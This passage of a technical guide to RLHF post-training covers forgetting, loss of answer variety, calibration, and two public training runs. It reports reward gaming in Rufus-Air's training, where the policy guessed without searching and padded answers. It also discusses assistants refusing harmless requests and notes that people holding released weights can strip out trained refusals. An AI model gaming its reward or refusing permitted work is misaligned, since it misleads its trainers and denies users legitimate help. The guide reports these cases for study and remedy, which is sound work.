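A team that has added a remedy, such as a length penalty, should run the same audit on a model trained without the remedy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers, including every standard reward model benchmark, can show whether a remedy removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. To find out, the team has to measure the trained policy's own answers for other habits too. None of the 30 published remedies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test from a second starting model, because the same reward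 model can work well with one policy and badly with another. The reading in step 6 is meant to catch habits that nobody thought to measure.

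## What preference training can damage

Even a reward model with no errors would score only answers to the prompts in the training set. The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so updates that improve its conversation can also make it worse at tasks outside that set, such as translation, without lowering the reward.

### InstructGPT's losses and the pretraining mix

Ouyang and colleagues found such losses in InstructGPT and called them an "alignment tax". After PPO, the model did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions about a passage that need counting or arithmetic), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a description) and translation from French. The table gives few-shot scores for the 175B models.

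| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

F1 and BLEU count words or phrases shared with a reference answer, so a correct but wordier reply scores lower, and some of the drop may come from a change of style. The PPO runs also started from a different SFT model than the one in the SFT column, trained for 2 epochs instead of 16, on data that included 10 per cent pretraining text.

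The last column shows the remedy, which adds a second term to the objective:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a piece of pretraining text, so the new term is the ordinary pretraining objective with weight γ. OpenAI used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. It included eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated, which doubled the training time. Labellers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained with plain PPO.

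The researchers also tried raising the KL penalty coefficient, β, to 2.0 on the 1.3B model, a hundred times the default. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the models only on answers to customers' requests, so it does little to protect abilities those requests seldom use.

The pretraining mix also has drawbacks. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 75 per cent after PPO, but only to 69 per cent with the mix, perhaps because web text repeats the misconceptions the test asks about. When the team trained the 1.3B model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below them.

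If a release includes the model's weights but not its pretraining corpus, a trainer can use public web text, code and reference works instead, after checking that the base model's loss on them is not unusually high.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Lambert summarizes two 2025 studies that found that on-policy reinforcement learning forgets much less than supervised fine-tuning. One of them, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), trained models on one task at a time and measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including maths and safety. In the supervised runs, models imitated correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. A negative drop means accuracy rose slightly.

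| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
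| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The gap in forgetting arose because the model learned from its own current answers. The KL penalty does not explain it, since GRPO caused about as little forgetting without the penalty in nearly every case. Fine-tuning on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but sampling new ones from the current model at the start of each epoch removed most of it.

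In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) use a small image classifier to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. The network had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so many labellings were correct. Supervised training taught one arbitrary labelling, which could be far from what the network already did. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, and the network settled on a solution close to its existing behaviour. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the network forgot of an older task. When the researchers instead used the correct labelling closest to the original network for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

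Lambert cites an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, but that figure comes from the digit classifier. For language models, R² was 0.71. Chen and colleagues also found that the relationship did not always hold in their runs, and in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the reinforcement learning model kept more of its earlier ability than the supervised model despite a larger KL divergence.

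Applying these findings to RLHF raises more serious doubts. Both studies started from finished assistants, not base models, and used right-or-wrong rewards. InstructGPT's PPO stage was on-policy and had a KL penalty, yet the model still ended 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD. A learned reward that favours a conversational style may change a model in ways that a reward for correct answers does not. Preference training on fixed pairs may not reduce forgetting at all compared with SFT. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SimPO, a relative of DPO, to train a model on answers from other models, it forgot about as much as it did with SFT. Tülu 2's large fall on a multilingual reading test after DPO fits that result.

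The supervised runs may also look worse than a careful SFT stage would. Chen and colleagues' default learning rate for fine-tuning on a model's own answers was 10⁻⁴, twenty times the rate used for Tülu 3 8B. A tenth of that rate caused less forgetting, but the model fell short on the target task. The choice of teacher also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two models fine-tuned on answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot far more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher. The Qwen model even beat the reinforcement learning models on a set of hard science questions outside its training.

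Two theoretical papers suggest why training a model to imitate examples can harm it even when every example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple model in which fitting the style of the examples changes decisions that the network used to get right. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. In this mixture, the loss from supervised training on new data alone is lowest when the old behaviour has zero weight, because nothing in the loss rewards keeping it. Replaying some old data during training prevents this.

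Replay can work without the original corpus. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that replays a model's own outputs as the model learns a series of tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.9 points. A replay budget of 10 per cent reduced the drop to 0.7 points, and 1 per cent reduced it to 2.3. A sensible combination for an SFT stage is therefore a teacher from the same model family, a low learning rate and a little replay.

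### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also undo its own progress. With right-or-wrong rewards, a prompt gives GRPO no learning signal once every sampled answer is correct, because all the advantages are zero. Updates for other prompts keep changing the weights, and nothing corrects the model on the solved prompt until it starts failing again. If the model stops producing correct answers to that prompt altogether, GRPO has none to reinforce.

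Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated this effect by saving the successful answers from GRPO runs and using them for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on programming problems, the ordered run ended 12.4 points below the best success rates it had reached on each problem, and the shuffled run ended 4.3 points below. With 64 attempts per problem, the ordered run solved 71.2 per cent of problems at least once, compared with 77.6 per cent for the shuffled run. Qwen3-1.7B-Base showed a similar but milder pattern.

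Adding earlier successes to each reinforcement learning step reduced the forgetting, with equal or better final accuracy. Shen and colleagues used only verifiable rewards, so the size of the effect in RLHF is unknown. A learned reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, so prompts would not drop out of training in quite this way.

### Counting lost answers one by one

An average score can hide a lot of forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models' results on each question before and after training. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-choice questions and its accuracy falls from 80 to 78 per cent. It might now get 100 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 80 right that it used to get wrong.

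Some of the 100 were lucky guesses. If the model guesses evenly among k choices when it doesn't know, the expected share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

which is 0.20 / 3 × 0.22, or about 1.5 per cent. The corrected figure for forgetting is therefore 8.5 per cent, four times the fall in the average.

Across almost 30 before-and-after comparisons, Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting from instruction tuning. Models lost the most on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved at maths. Larger models generally forgot less. Reasoning training produced such similar patterns with SFT and reinforcement learning that the researchers did not separate the two, which is another reason for caution about the 2025 findings.

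The method counts any failure to give the expected answer. Some models trained heavily on code put their answers inside Python programs, where the scoring software could miss them. Harmon and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness, so the result on a question that a model gets right half the time can change without any training. Testing the unchanged base model twice would show how often that happens.

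Averaging the weights from before and after training needs no data, and it reduced the losses from RLHF in a 2024 paper cited by Harmon and colleagues. It did not reliably help in their own tests. For two of the three models they tried, even a small share of the base weights made the results worse.

### Answers that become alike

The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) credits work by Kirk and colleagues, first released in 2023, with early evidence that alignment training makes a model's answers less varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt asks for a random choice among equally likely options, more than 94 per cent of calls return the same one. In some cases, the top option's score is over 14 points higher than the next option's, giving odds of more than a million to one. Sampling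 at a temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. A comparison with base models indicates that post-training makes the problem worse.

Accounts differ on which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites Jang and colleagues, who found that random choices became more lopsided at every stage. Both may be right, since they measured different things. Liu's most quoted figure is that after alignment, for 40 to 79 per cent of TruthfulQA questions, all the sampled answers to a given question have the same meaning. That isn't obviously a defect, because a factual question usually has one right answer, so stories, names and suggestions are a better test of lost variety.

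One proposed cause, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes, is typicality bias: labellers prefer text that feels familiar. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality q plus a bonus α log π_ref for being likely under the reference model. The optimal policy then becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp( q(x, y) / β )

If one of two equally good story openings is four times as likely as the other, then with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 the exponent is 3, and training raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 64 to 1. Variety shrinks even though the labellers judged quality perfectly, and a weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) reduces it further.

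Repetition in the training data is another cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. It also cites evidence that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions. This may be partly because many recipes use example answers from the same few strong models. A team can at least check its own examples for repetition before training by counting names, openings and plots.

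To measure the loss of diversity, a team can sample 20 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts from the base, SFT and final models, then group answers that mean the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses a ratio R that equals 2 when a model has half as many effective choices as its data. A common way to count effective choices is to take the exponential of the entropy, so ten equally likely names count as 10. If one name has a probability of 91 per cent and the other nine have 1 per cent each, the count is about 1.6.

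Verbalized sampling can increase variety without further training. The user asks the model for, say, five jokes with a probability for each, and a program randomly picks one according to those probabilities. This also works with models available only through an API. Teams that control the training can change the preference pairs instead. DivPO, for example, favours good answers that are also rare. Some loss of variety is welcome because a base model's samples include many bad answers, so evaluations need to measure quality as well as variety.

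### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Rewarding correct answers can damage calibration. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and those probabilities match how often each is right on such questions. Sampling from them gives a correct answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time, while always choosing the first answer is correct 70 per cent of the time. Training therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 1, although it is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

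Laubrock found a related change in how models use stated odds. If a prompt says that 80 per cent of the texts are AI-written instead of half, an ideal judge raises its log-odds that any given text is AI-written by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Base models shifted their log-odds by less than this, and most post-trained models shifted theirs by more. Yao and colleagues also found that post-training greatly widened the margin by which a model favoured its preferred answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

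The confidence a model expresses in words is a separate issue, because labellers may reward an assured tone. But the damage depends on the reward, as Lamparth and colleagues showed by comparing runs with and without a length penalty.

A simple measurement sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. With n_b of N answers in group b, the expected calibration error is

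Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

A trainer can often correct much of the error in token probabilities by dividing the model's token scores by a temperature fitted on held-out questions. In a two-answer case, a temperature of about 4 turns a probability of 0.97 back into 0.70 without changing which answer comes first. This requires the full token scores, which downloaded weights provide. For confidence that the model states in its answer, the trainer can subtract (c − correct)² from the reward, where c is the stated confidence and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right 70 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.21 for claiming 70 per cent, so the model gets more reward for stating its confidence accurately.

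### Refusing harmless requests

In 2023, several assistants refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and Lambert shows Claude 2.1 doing the same for Python processes on a server. He argues that RLHF itself is not to blame. The developers' data and guidelines determined how readily the models refused, and system prompts and separate safety filters also contributed. These refusals have become less prominent as developers settled on a narrower set of harms.

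A model can learn to refuse harmless prompts from lopsided data. If 95 of 100 training prompts that contain the word "kill" call for a refusal, refusing all of them is right 95 per cent of the time. A team can correct this directly by adding harmless prompts with the same vocabulary and giving them full answers, both in the SFT examples and in the preference pairs. Before reinforcement learning, the team can check that its reward model scores those answers above a polite refusal.

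A test of refusals on harmless prompts also needs a matched set of harmful prompts, because a model that complies with everything never refuses a harmless request. With 300 harmless prompts and a refusal rate of 10 per cent, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The SFT checkpoint is usually a better comparison than the base model, which may fail to answer for reasons other than refusal. Lambert notes that unwanted refusals can be much harder to remove from a finished assistant, and recommends starting from a base model when this behaviour matters.

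### Tracing a loss to its stage

Running the same test on an assistant and its base checkpoint shows whether post-training caused a loss, and testing checkpoints from the stages in between shows which stage caused it. Laubrock traced the worse authorship judgements to supervised fine-tuning this way.

The network's internal states can also show whether it has lost an ability or, as in that case, still has it but no longer uses it in its answers. To find where the change was, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The results suggested it was in the early layers.

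Laubrock changed the model's answers by adding only 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgements of chat messages were reversed. Retraining on a lost skill can work quickly and still fail on a different kind of text, so it needs testing on text unlike the new examples.

### A before-and-after test

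Most of this test is automatic, and a team can prepare it before the first training run.

1. Keep the base model and a checkpoint from the end of every stage. Give the base model few-shot prompts to teach it the format, and give the others their chat template.
2. Ask each model 1,000 questions with known answers, spread over knowledge, culture, reading, maths, code and any language that matters to the users. Record every answer, and run the base model twice to measure chance changes.
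3. Count questions lost and gained between neighbouring checkpoints. With 100 lost and 80 gained, the standard error of the net change is √180 / 1,000, or 1.3 points, so a net loss of 2 points could be chance. If 40 of the 100 lost questions concern one subject, that deserves a closer look.
4. Read 30 of the lost answers. If the right answer is there in the wrong format, correct the scoring before changing the training.
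5. Measure variety on the open-ended prompts, calibration on the factual questions, and refusals on the matched harmless and harmful requests.
6. Change the first stage at which a loss appears. After SFT, try a lower learning rate, replay or examples from a closer teacher. After DPO or reinforcement learning, try an earlier checkpoint, then add pretraining text. Repeat the whole test afterwards, because the remedy may have moved the loss to another ability.

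## Two complete training runs

Most of the experiments so far isolate one stage of training. Two public recipes run every stage in order, from a base checkpoint to a finished assistant. A tutorial from Thinking Machines trains a 9B model in about an hour and a half. Amazon's Rufus-Air, published in September 2026, used as many as 512 GPUs at once. Both took their RLHF prompts from Anthropic's 2022 helpful and harmless data.

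### A 9B model in an hour and a half

Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 407* starts from Qwen3.5-9B-Base and repeats InstructGPT's three stages on the company's Tinker service. Each stage trains low-rank adapters of rank 64, in batches of 256.

| Stage | Data | Learning rate | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No Robots (answers by people) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | About 37, one pass | Held-out loss from 1.99 to 1.92 |
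| Preference model | Anthropic's pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | About 630, one pass | Held-out loss from about 7 to 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts from the same pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | Win rate from about 45% to 70% |

The first two stages take about 20 minutes together, and the 40 steps of reinforcement learning take an hour.

SFT lowered the loss by only 0.07, which means that the model gave the right tokens about 7 per cent more probability. The base model could probably answer questions already and mainly had to learn the format.

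The preference model compares two answers to a prompt instead of scoring each one separately. According to Thinking Machines' documentation page *tinker_cookbook.preference.PreferenceModelFromChatRenderer*, the program samples a single token (A, B or Tie) and converts it to −1, 1 or 0, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

The loss gives a rough idea of how good this judge is. Guessing at random between A and B gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The loss reached about 0.7 after 40 steps, so until then the model had learned little more than to reply with one of the two letters. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 76 per cent of the time. A judge that was right that often, and always gave its choice a probability of 76 per cent, would have a loss of 0.55.

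In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generates four answers to each prompt, and the preference model compares every pair in both orders. This takes 12 comparisons per prompt, or 3,072 for a step with 256 prompts. An answer's reward depends on the fraction of its comparisons it wins. Thinking Machines' *RLHF worked example* calls this a form of self-play, because the policy's answers are compared only with each other.

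Self-play makes the training reward useless as a measure of progress. Every win for one answer is a loss for another, so the average reward stays the same however much the answers improve. A flat reward curve is therefore normal, although it would suggest a fault in a run with a scoring reward model.

The tutorial therefore tracks a separate win rate on 256 held-out comparisons from Anthropic's data, presumably measured against the answers already in the data. This rate reaches about 70 per cent after 40 steps, though it varies from 65 to 80 between runs. It rises to about 93 per cent by step 60 and levels off at around 98 per cent after about 200 steps. A full pass through the prompts would take about 630 steps and 15 hours.

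The preference model that supplies the reward also judges the answers for these win rates. The rise from 45 to 98 per cent shows that the optimization works, but it is weak evidence that people would like the answers better. Some of the gain may well be real, since the answers in Anthropic's data came from much weaker models. Some may be over-optimization, which this measure can't distinguish from real improvement. The tutorial's settings also include no KL penalty, so training for 200 steps without another judge would be risky.

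Thinking Machines also prints one answer from the base model and one from the final model to a question about learning a new programming language. The base model gives a paragraph of advice, then writes the user's next question and starts answering it. The final model gives two sentences of advice, followed by a blank line and "User:". Thinking Machines explains elsewhere in its documentation that this sequence is the stop signal in the run's plain-text format, so the final model ended its turn correctly. A finished product would hide the marker.

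The tutorial has no sample from the SFT model, which had probably already learned to stop. The final model's advice is also not clearly better than the base model's, which was more specific. The run is good evidence that one person can get all three stages working in an afternoon, but it doesn't establish much about what the reinforcement learning added. Sampling the SFT model on the same prompts and using a judge from another model family would fix much of this with little extra work.

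### Rufus-Air's eight stages

Chang and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai that uses 12 billion of its 106 billion weights for each token. Each stage continued from the previous stage's checkpoint.

| Stage | Source of the reward | GPUs | Main test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 512 | – |
| Reasoning | Answer checks | 64 | GPQA, science questions: 68.2 to 73.5 |
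| Programming contests | Unit tests | 256 | LiveCodeBench: 68.6 to 75.9 |
| Following instructions | Code checks and an AI judge | 64 | Multi-challenge, long conversations: 31.1 to 55.8 |
| General tool use | Check of the final database | 128 | MCP-Atlas: 35.0 to 42.8 |
| Software agent | Unit tests | 128 | SWE-bench Verified: 65.6 to 67.8 |
| Web search | AI judge with a known answer | 128 | BrowseComp: 34.2 to 37.2 |
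| RLHF | Published reward model | 72 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing: 38.6 to 53.0 |

The SFT stage used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, and the team neither rewrote the answers nor paid for new ones. Example counts give a misleading picture of this mix. General tool use supplied 40 per cent of the examples but only 14 per cent of the tokens that counted towards the loss. Maths and software-agent tasks supplied 19 per cent of the examples but 49 per cent of those tokens, because their answers are long.

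Three passes through the data took 512 GPUs about 13 days, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours. The training loss kept falling, from 0.84 to 0.34, but test scores levelled off during the first pass. Chang and colleagues therefore continued from step 3,799 of 7,112. A team that copies the recipe could probably stop after one pass, which took 105 hours, and cut their largest reported use of compute by about two thirds.

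The SFT checkpoint already beat Z.ai's finished assistant, GLM-4.5-Air, on several tests. It scored 57.8 against 33.6 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and 90.8 against 84.2 on the 2025 AIME maths competition. It scored lower on GPQA, with 68.2 against 73.9.

### Ordering stages by how easily a reward can be gamed

Chang and colleagues' reason for putting RLHF last also explains most of the order of the earlier stages. Answer checks and unit tests, the rewards that are hardest to game, come first, so training spends less time optimizing rewards that are easier to game.

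The instruction-following stage was an exception, since it used an AI judge but ran before two stages with purely automatic checks. The model was already close to doing what the judge rewarded, which left little room for gaming it, and no serious gaming was observed at that stage.

Their argument for running RLHF last is weaker than it looks. Each reward is active only during its own stage, so a short RLHF stage limits exposure to its reward at any point in the order. Running it last has other advantages. No later stage can build on bad habits from RLHF or undo its improvements in style. Answers had also grown longer during SFT and some of the later training without becoming more useful, and a final RLHF stage could correct that. The disadvantage is that no later stage can repair what RLHF damages.

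Nobody has compared the full order of stages with another. Chang and colleagues found that instruction training produced larger gains when it followed the reasoning stage than when it followed SFT directly. But even in a good order, later stages can undo earlier gains, because every stage changes the same weights. The software-agent stage raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 65.6 to 67.8, but the final model scored 65.6 again. The team did not run the benchmark between the last two stages, so either could have caused the drop.

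The run also produced two clear examples of reward gaming before RLHF began. In the web search stage, a small bonus for giving an answer in the required format led the policy to guess without searching. The team removed the bonus and gave positive rewards only to answers that followed at least two successful tool calls. In the instruction stage, adding criteria for optional content led the policy to write long, repetitive answers to satisfy as many criteria as possible. Using only the necessary criteria made its answers shorter.

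Two runs in the web search stage differed only in whether they used GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can magnify noise in the judge's scores. On held-out questions, the policy scored between 55.8 and 64.8 without the division and between 49.7 and 58.7 with it.

### The RLHF stage

The team trained the policy with GRPO, using rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a published reward model. Each iteration used 768 prompts with five answers to each. The team kept the checkpoint from iteration 29, after training on about 22,000 of the 75,815 available prompts.

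A linear penalty lowered the scores of overlong answers, but only when those scores were positive. This rule is odd because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a cutoff at zero penalizes an arbitrary subset of the overlong answers. Before copying the rule, it helps to check where the new reward model's scores fall.

Chang and colleagues considered prompts from three public preference datasets. They removed examples with missing or broken answers and scored the rest with the reward model.

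| Dataset | Pairs kept | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected | Average tokens, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 53,502 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 439 |
| Anthropic's data | 75,815 | −4.2 | −8.4 | 79 |

Their trial runs led to three negative findings:

- Anthropic's prompts without the filtering made the model noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding and following instructions.
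- HelpSteer3's prompts were more varied, but the reward model could not score the policy's answers to them reliably. The reward rose slowly while science reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts about complex instructions and tool use were unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer met all the requirements.

HelpSteer3 had the widest gap between preferred and rejected answers, so a reward model that separates a dataset's existing answers well may still score the policy's own answers unreliably. The team settled on the filtered Anthropic prompts, the oldest and simplest of the three sets, and discarded their human labels. The practical lesson for a team with a published reward model is to choose prompts whose answers the model can score reliably, even if those prompts are less interesting. Chang and colleagues describe these trials without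 giving scores, so it is hard to know how large the differences were.

The RLHF stage raised the model's Arena-Hard v2 scores by 6 points on hard prompts and 14 on creative writing. These gains are better evidence than the tutorial's win rate because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had no part in the reward. However, the judge compared the model's answers with those of a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is not hard for a 2026 model to beat. Scores on the other tests the team tracked during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, for example, and AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.8.

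### Three assistants from one base model

Two other groups have trained assistants from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, so recipes can be compared without a difference in pretraining. Z.ai made GLM-4.5-Air, and the American company Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3. Chang and colleagues tested all three with the same software.

| Test | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
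| Multi-challenge | 65.8 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 82.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 70.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| BrowseComp | 37.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 89.1 | 55.0 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 |

The maths scores are close, but the instruction-following scores differ by more than 40 points. Even with the same base model, post-training makes a large difference to some skills.

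The size of Rufus-Air's lead on agent tasks is less certain, because Chang and colleagues tested most of those skills with the same software they had used for training. Z.ai's report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), gives GLM-4.5-Air a score of 57.6 on SWE-bench Verified with different software. That score would cut Rufus-Air's lead from 15 points to 8. Rufus-Air is also the newest of the three models, so Chang and colleagues could train it on datasets that did not exist when the others were trained.

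Creative writing is the only test in Amazon's comparison on which GLM-4.5-Air beats Rufus-Air. The three recipes differ in how they used preferences. For GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai trained specialist models for reasoning, agents and chat, then combined them by fine-tuning the base model on their answers. To improve general quality, it hired annotators to compare answers, trained a reward model on their labels, and added an AI judge with written criteria. This part used only about 5,000 prompts, balanced across 139 narrow categories. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of SFT followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, with no preference stage.

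The assistant with new human labels scored highest on creative writing, and the one with no preference training scored lowest. Too much else differed between the assistants to credit the labels for this result. Just before RLHF, Rufus-Air scored 38.6, below INTELLECT-3's 45.4, so its earlier stages had left it unusually weak at creative writing. Nobody measured at which stage that happened. Chang and colleagues say they have not tried a reward model tuned for style, which would cost less than collecting new labels.

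Rufus-Air had most of its lead over GLM-4.5-Air on hard prompts before RLHF, the final training stage. It already scored 83.1, 28 points above GLM-4.5-Air, and RLHF added 6 more. Someone who saw only the finished models could easily credit RLHF with the whole gap.

### What neither run tested

Neither team collected new human labels. The Tinker run used choices that people made in 2022 between older models' answers, and Rufus-Air's reward model was not trained on Rufus-Air's answers. The runs therefore can't show how much a team would gain by paying people to compare its own model's answers.

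People also did not judge either finished model. For Rufus-Air, 400 blind comparisons between the checkpoints before and after RLHF would take 40 hours at six minutes each and cost about $1,100 to $3,600 at the pay rates used earlier. By comparison, the SFT stage alone would cost about $320,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

Chang and colleagues wanted RLHF to make answers more harmless as well as more helpful, but they report no safety test. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO to train the policy on rewards for its own answers, but did not run DPO for comparison. A team with a similar SFT model could try DPO first and keep reinforcement learning, which is more expensive, only if people prefer its answers.

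## Releasing the trained model

A team can run its finished assistant on its own servers or publish the weights. No audit finds every fault, and this choice determines what the team can do about faults that users discover later.

### Control after release

When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could go back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could stop distributing it, but every existing copy would keep working.

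| Action | API-only model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | On every request | Only where the user installs a filter and leaves it on |
| Watch for misuse | Through accounts and logs | Only through what others report |
| Exclude a user | Close the account | Legal action under the licence, at most |
| Correct a fault | Replace the model for everyone | Publish a new version, which users may ignore |
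| Withdraw the model | Switch it off | Stop distributing it |

A separate filter is still worth publishing, as the developers of Qwen, Granite and Nemotron have done, because a business that builds a service on downloaded weights may well want one. Such a business has as much control over its service as any API provider, so much of the practical responsibility passes to the people who run the copies. Some of them will take less care than the original team. Several groups often modify an open model in turn, which also makes it hard to establish who introduced a fault.

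Publishing the weights is irreversible, so it makes sense to first offer the model to a limited group through a hosted service. The team can then read the logs, retrain if necessary and publish the corrected weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this staged release, but found no mention of it in the reports on ten widely downloaded model families from 2025.

### What trained refusals can do

People who have a model's weights can remove the refusals it learned in preference training. Preference training therefore shapes a released model's default behaviour but is not a lasting barrier to misuse.

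The model's default behavior still matters because many people will run the model without modifying it. Someone who asks about mixing cleaning products should get a warning, and someone in distress should get a careful reply. Neither has any reason to alter the model. But a team deciding whether a release is safe should assume that some users will have a version without refusals, and consider what that version could help them do.

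Keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data may give more durable protection. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for removing whole fields of technical knowledge than for shaping general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A model without the knowledge may still be able to use dangerous information in documents that a user supplies. The base model's developer chose the pretraining data, so a team that starts from someone else's model can only avoid adding such material during its own training.

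Developers publish little about these safeguards. For six of the ten model families, they at least briefly described selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after it had been deliberately modified to be harmful. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5, the family that includes Rufus-Air's base model, mentions none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for. Developers may have used safeguards without reporting them, so a team building on these models has to run its own tests.

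### What a further release adds

The base model is usually public already, so anyone with the skill and hardware can train it. The extra risk of publishing an assistant comes from what the new training added, compared with the base model and other assistants that people can already download.

Releasing a model trained mainly on ordinary chat mostly adds convenience, since users no longer need few-shot prompts. It adds even less if another group has already published a good assistant from the same base.

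A long course of training on software and tool use is different because few people could repeat it from the base checkpoint. Rufus-Air's SFT stage alone took about 160,000 GPU-hours. Before publishing such a model, a team should test it on the skills that worry it most, such as breaking into computer systems, and give the same tests to the base model and the best public assistants. A clear lead over both is a reason to delay the release and get specialist advice. However, this comparison can miss gradual gains, because if every developer measures only its own small step beyond the last public model, many harmless-looking steps can add up to a large one.

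Casper and colleagues write that open weights drive innovation, enable research on safety and security, let people adapt AI to their own needs, and spread access to it. The release of DeepSeek-R1, for example, let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Research on RLHF also depends on such releases, including the checkpoints from different training stages that Laubrock and Yao and colleagues compared.

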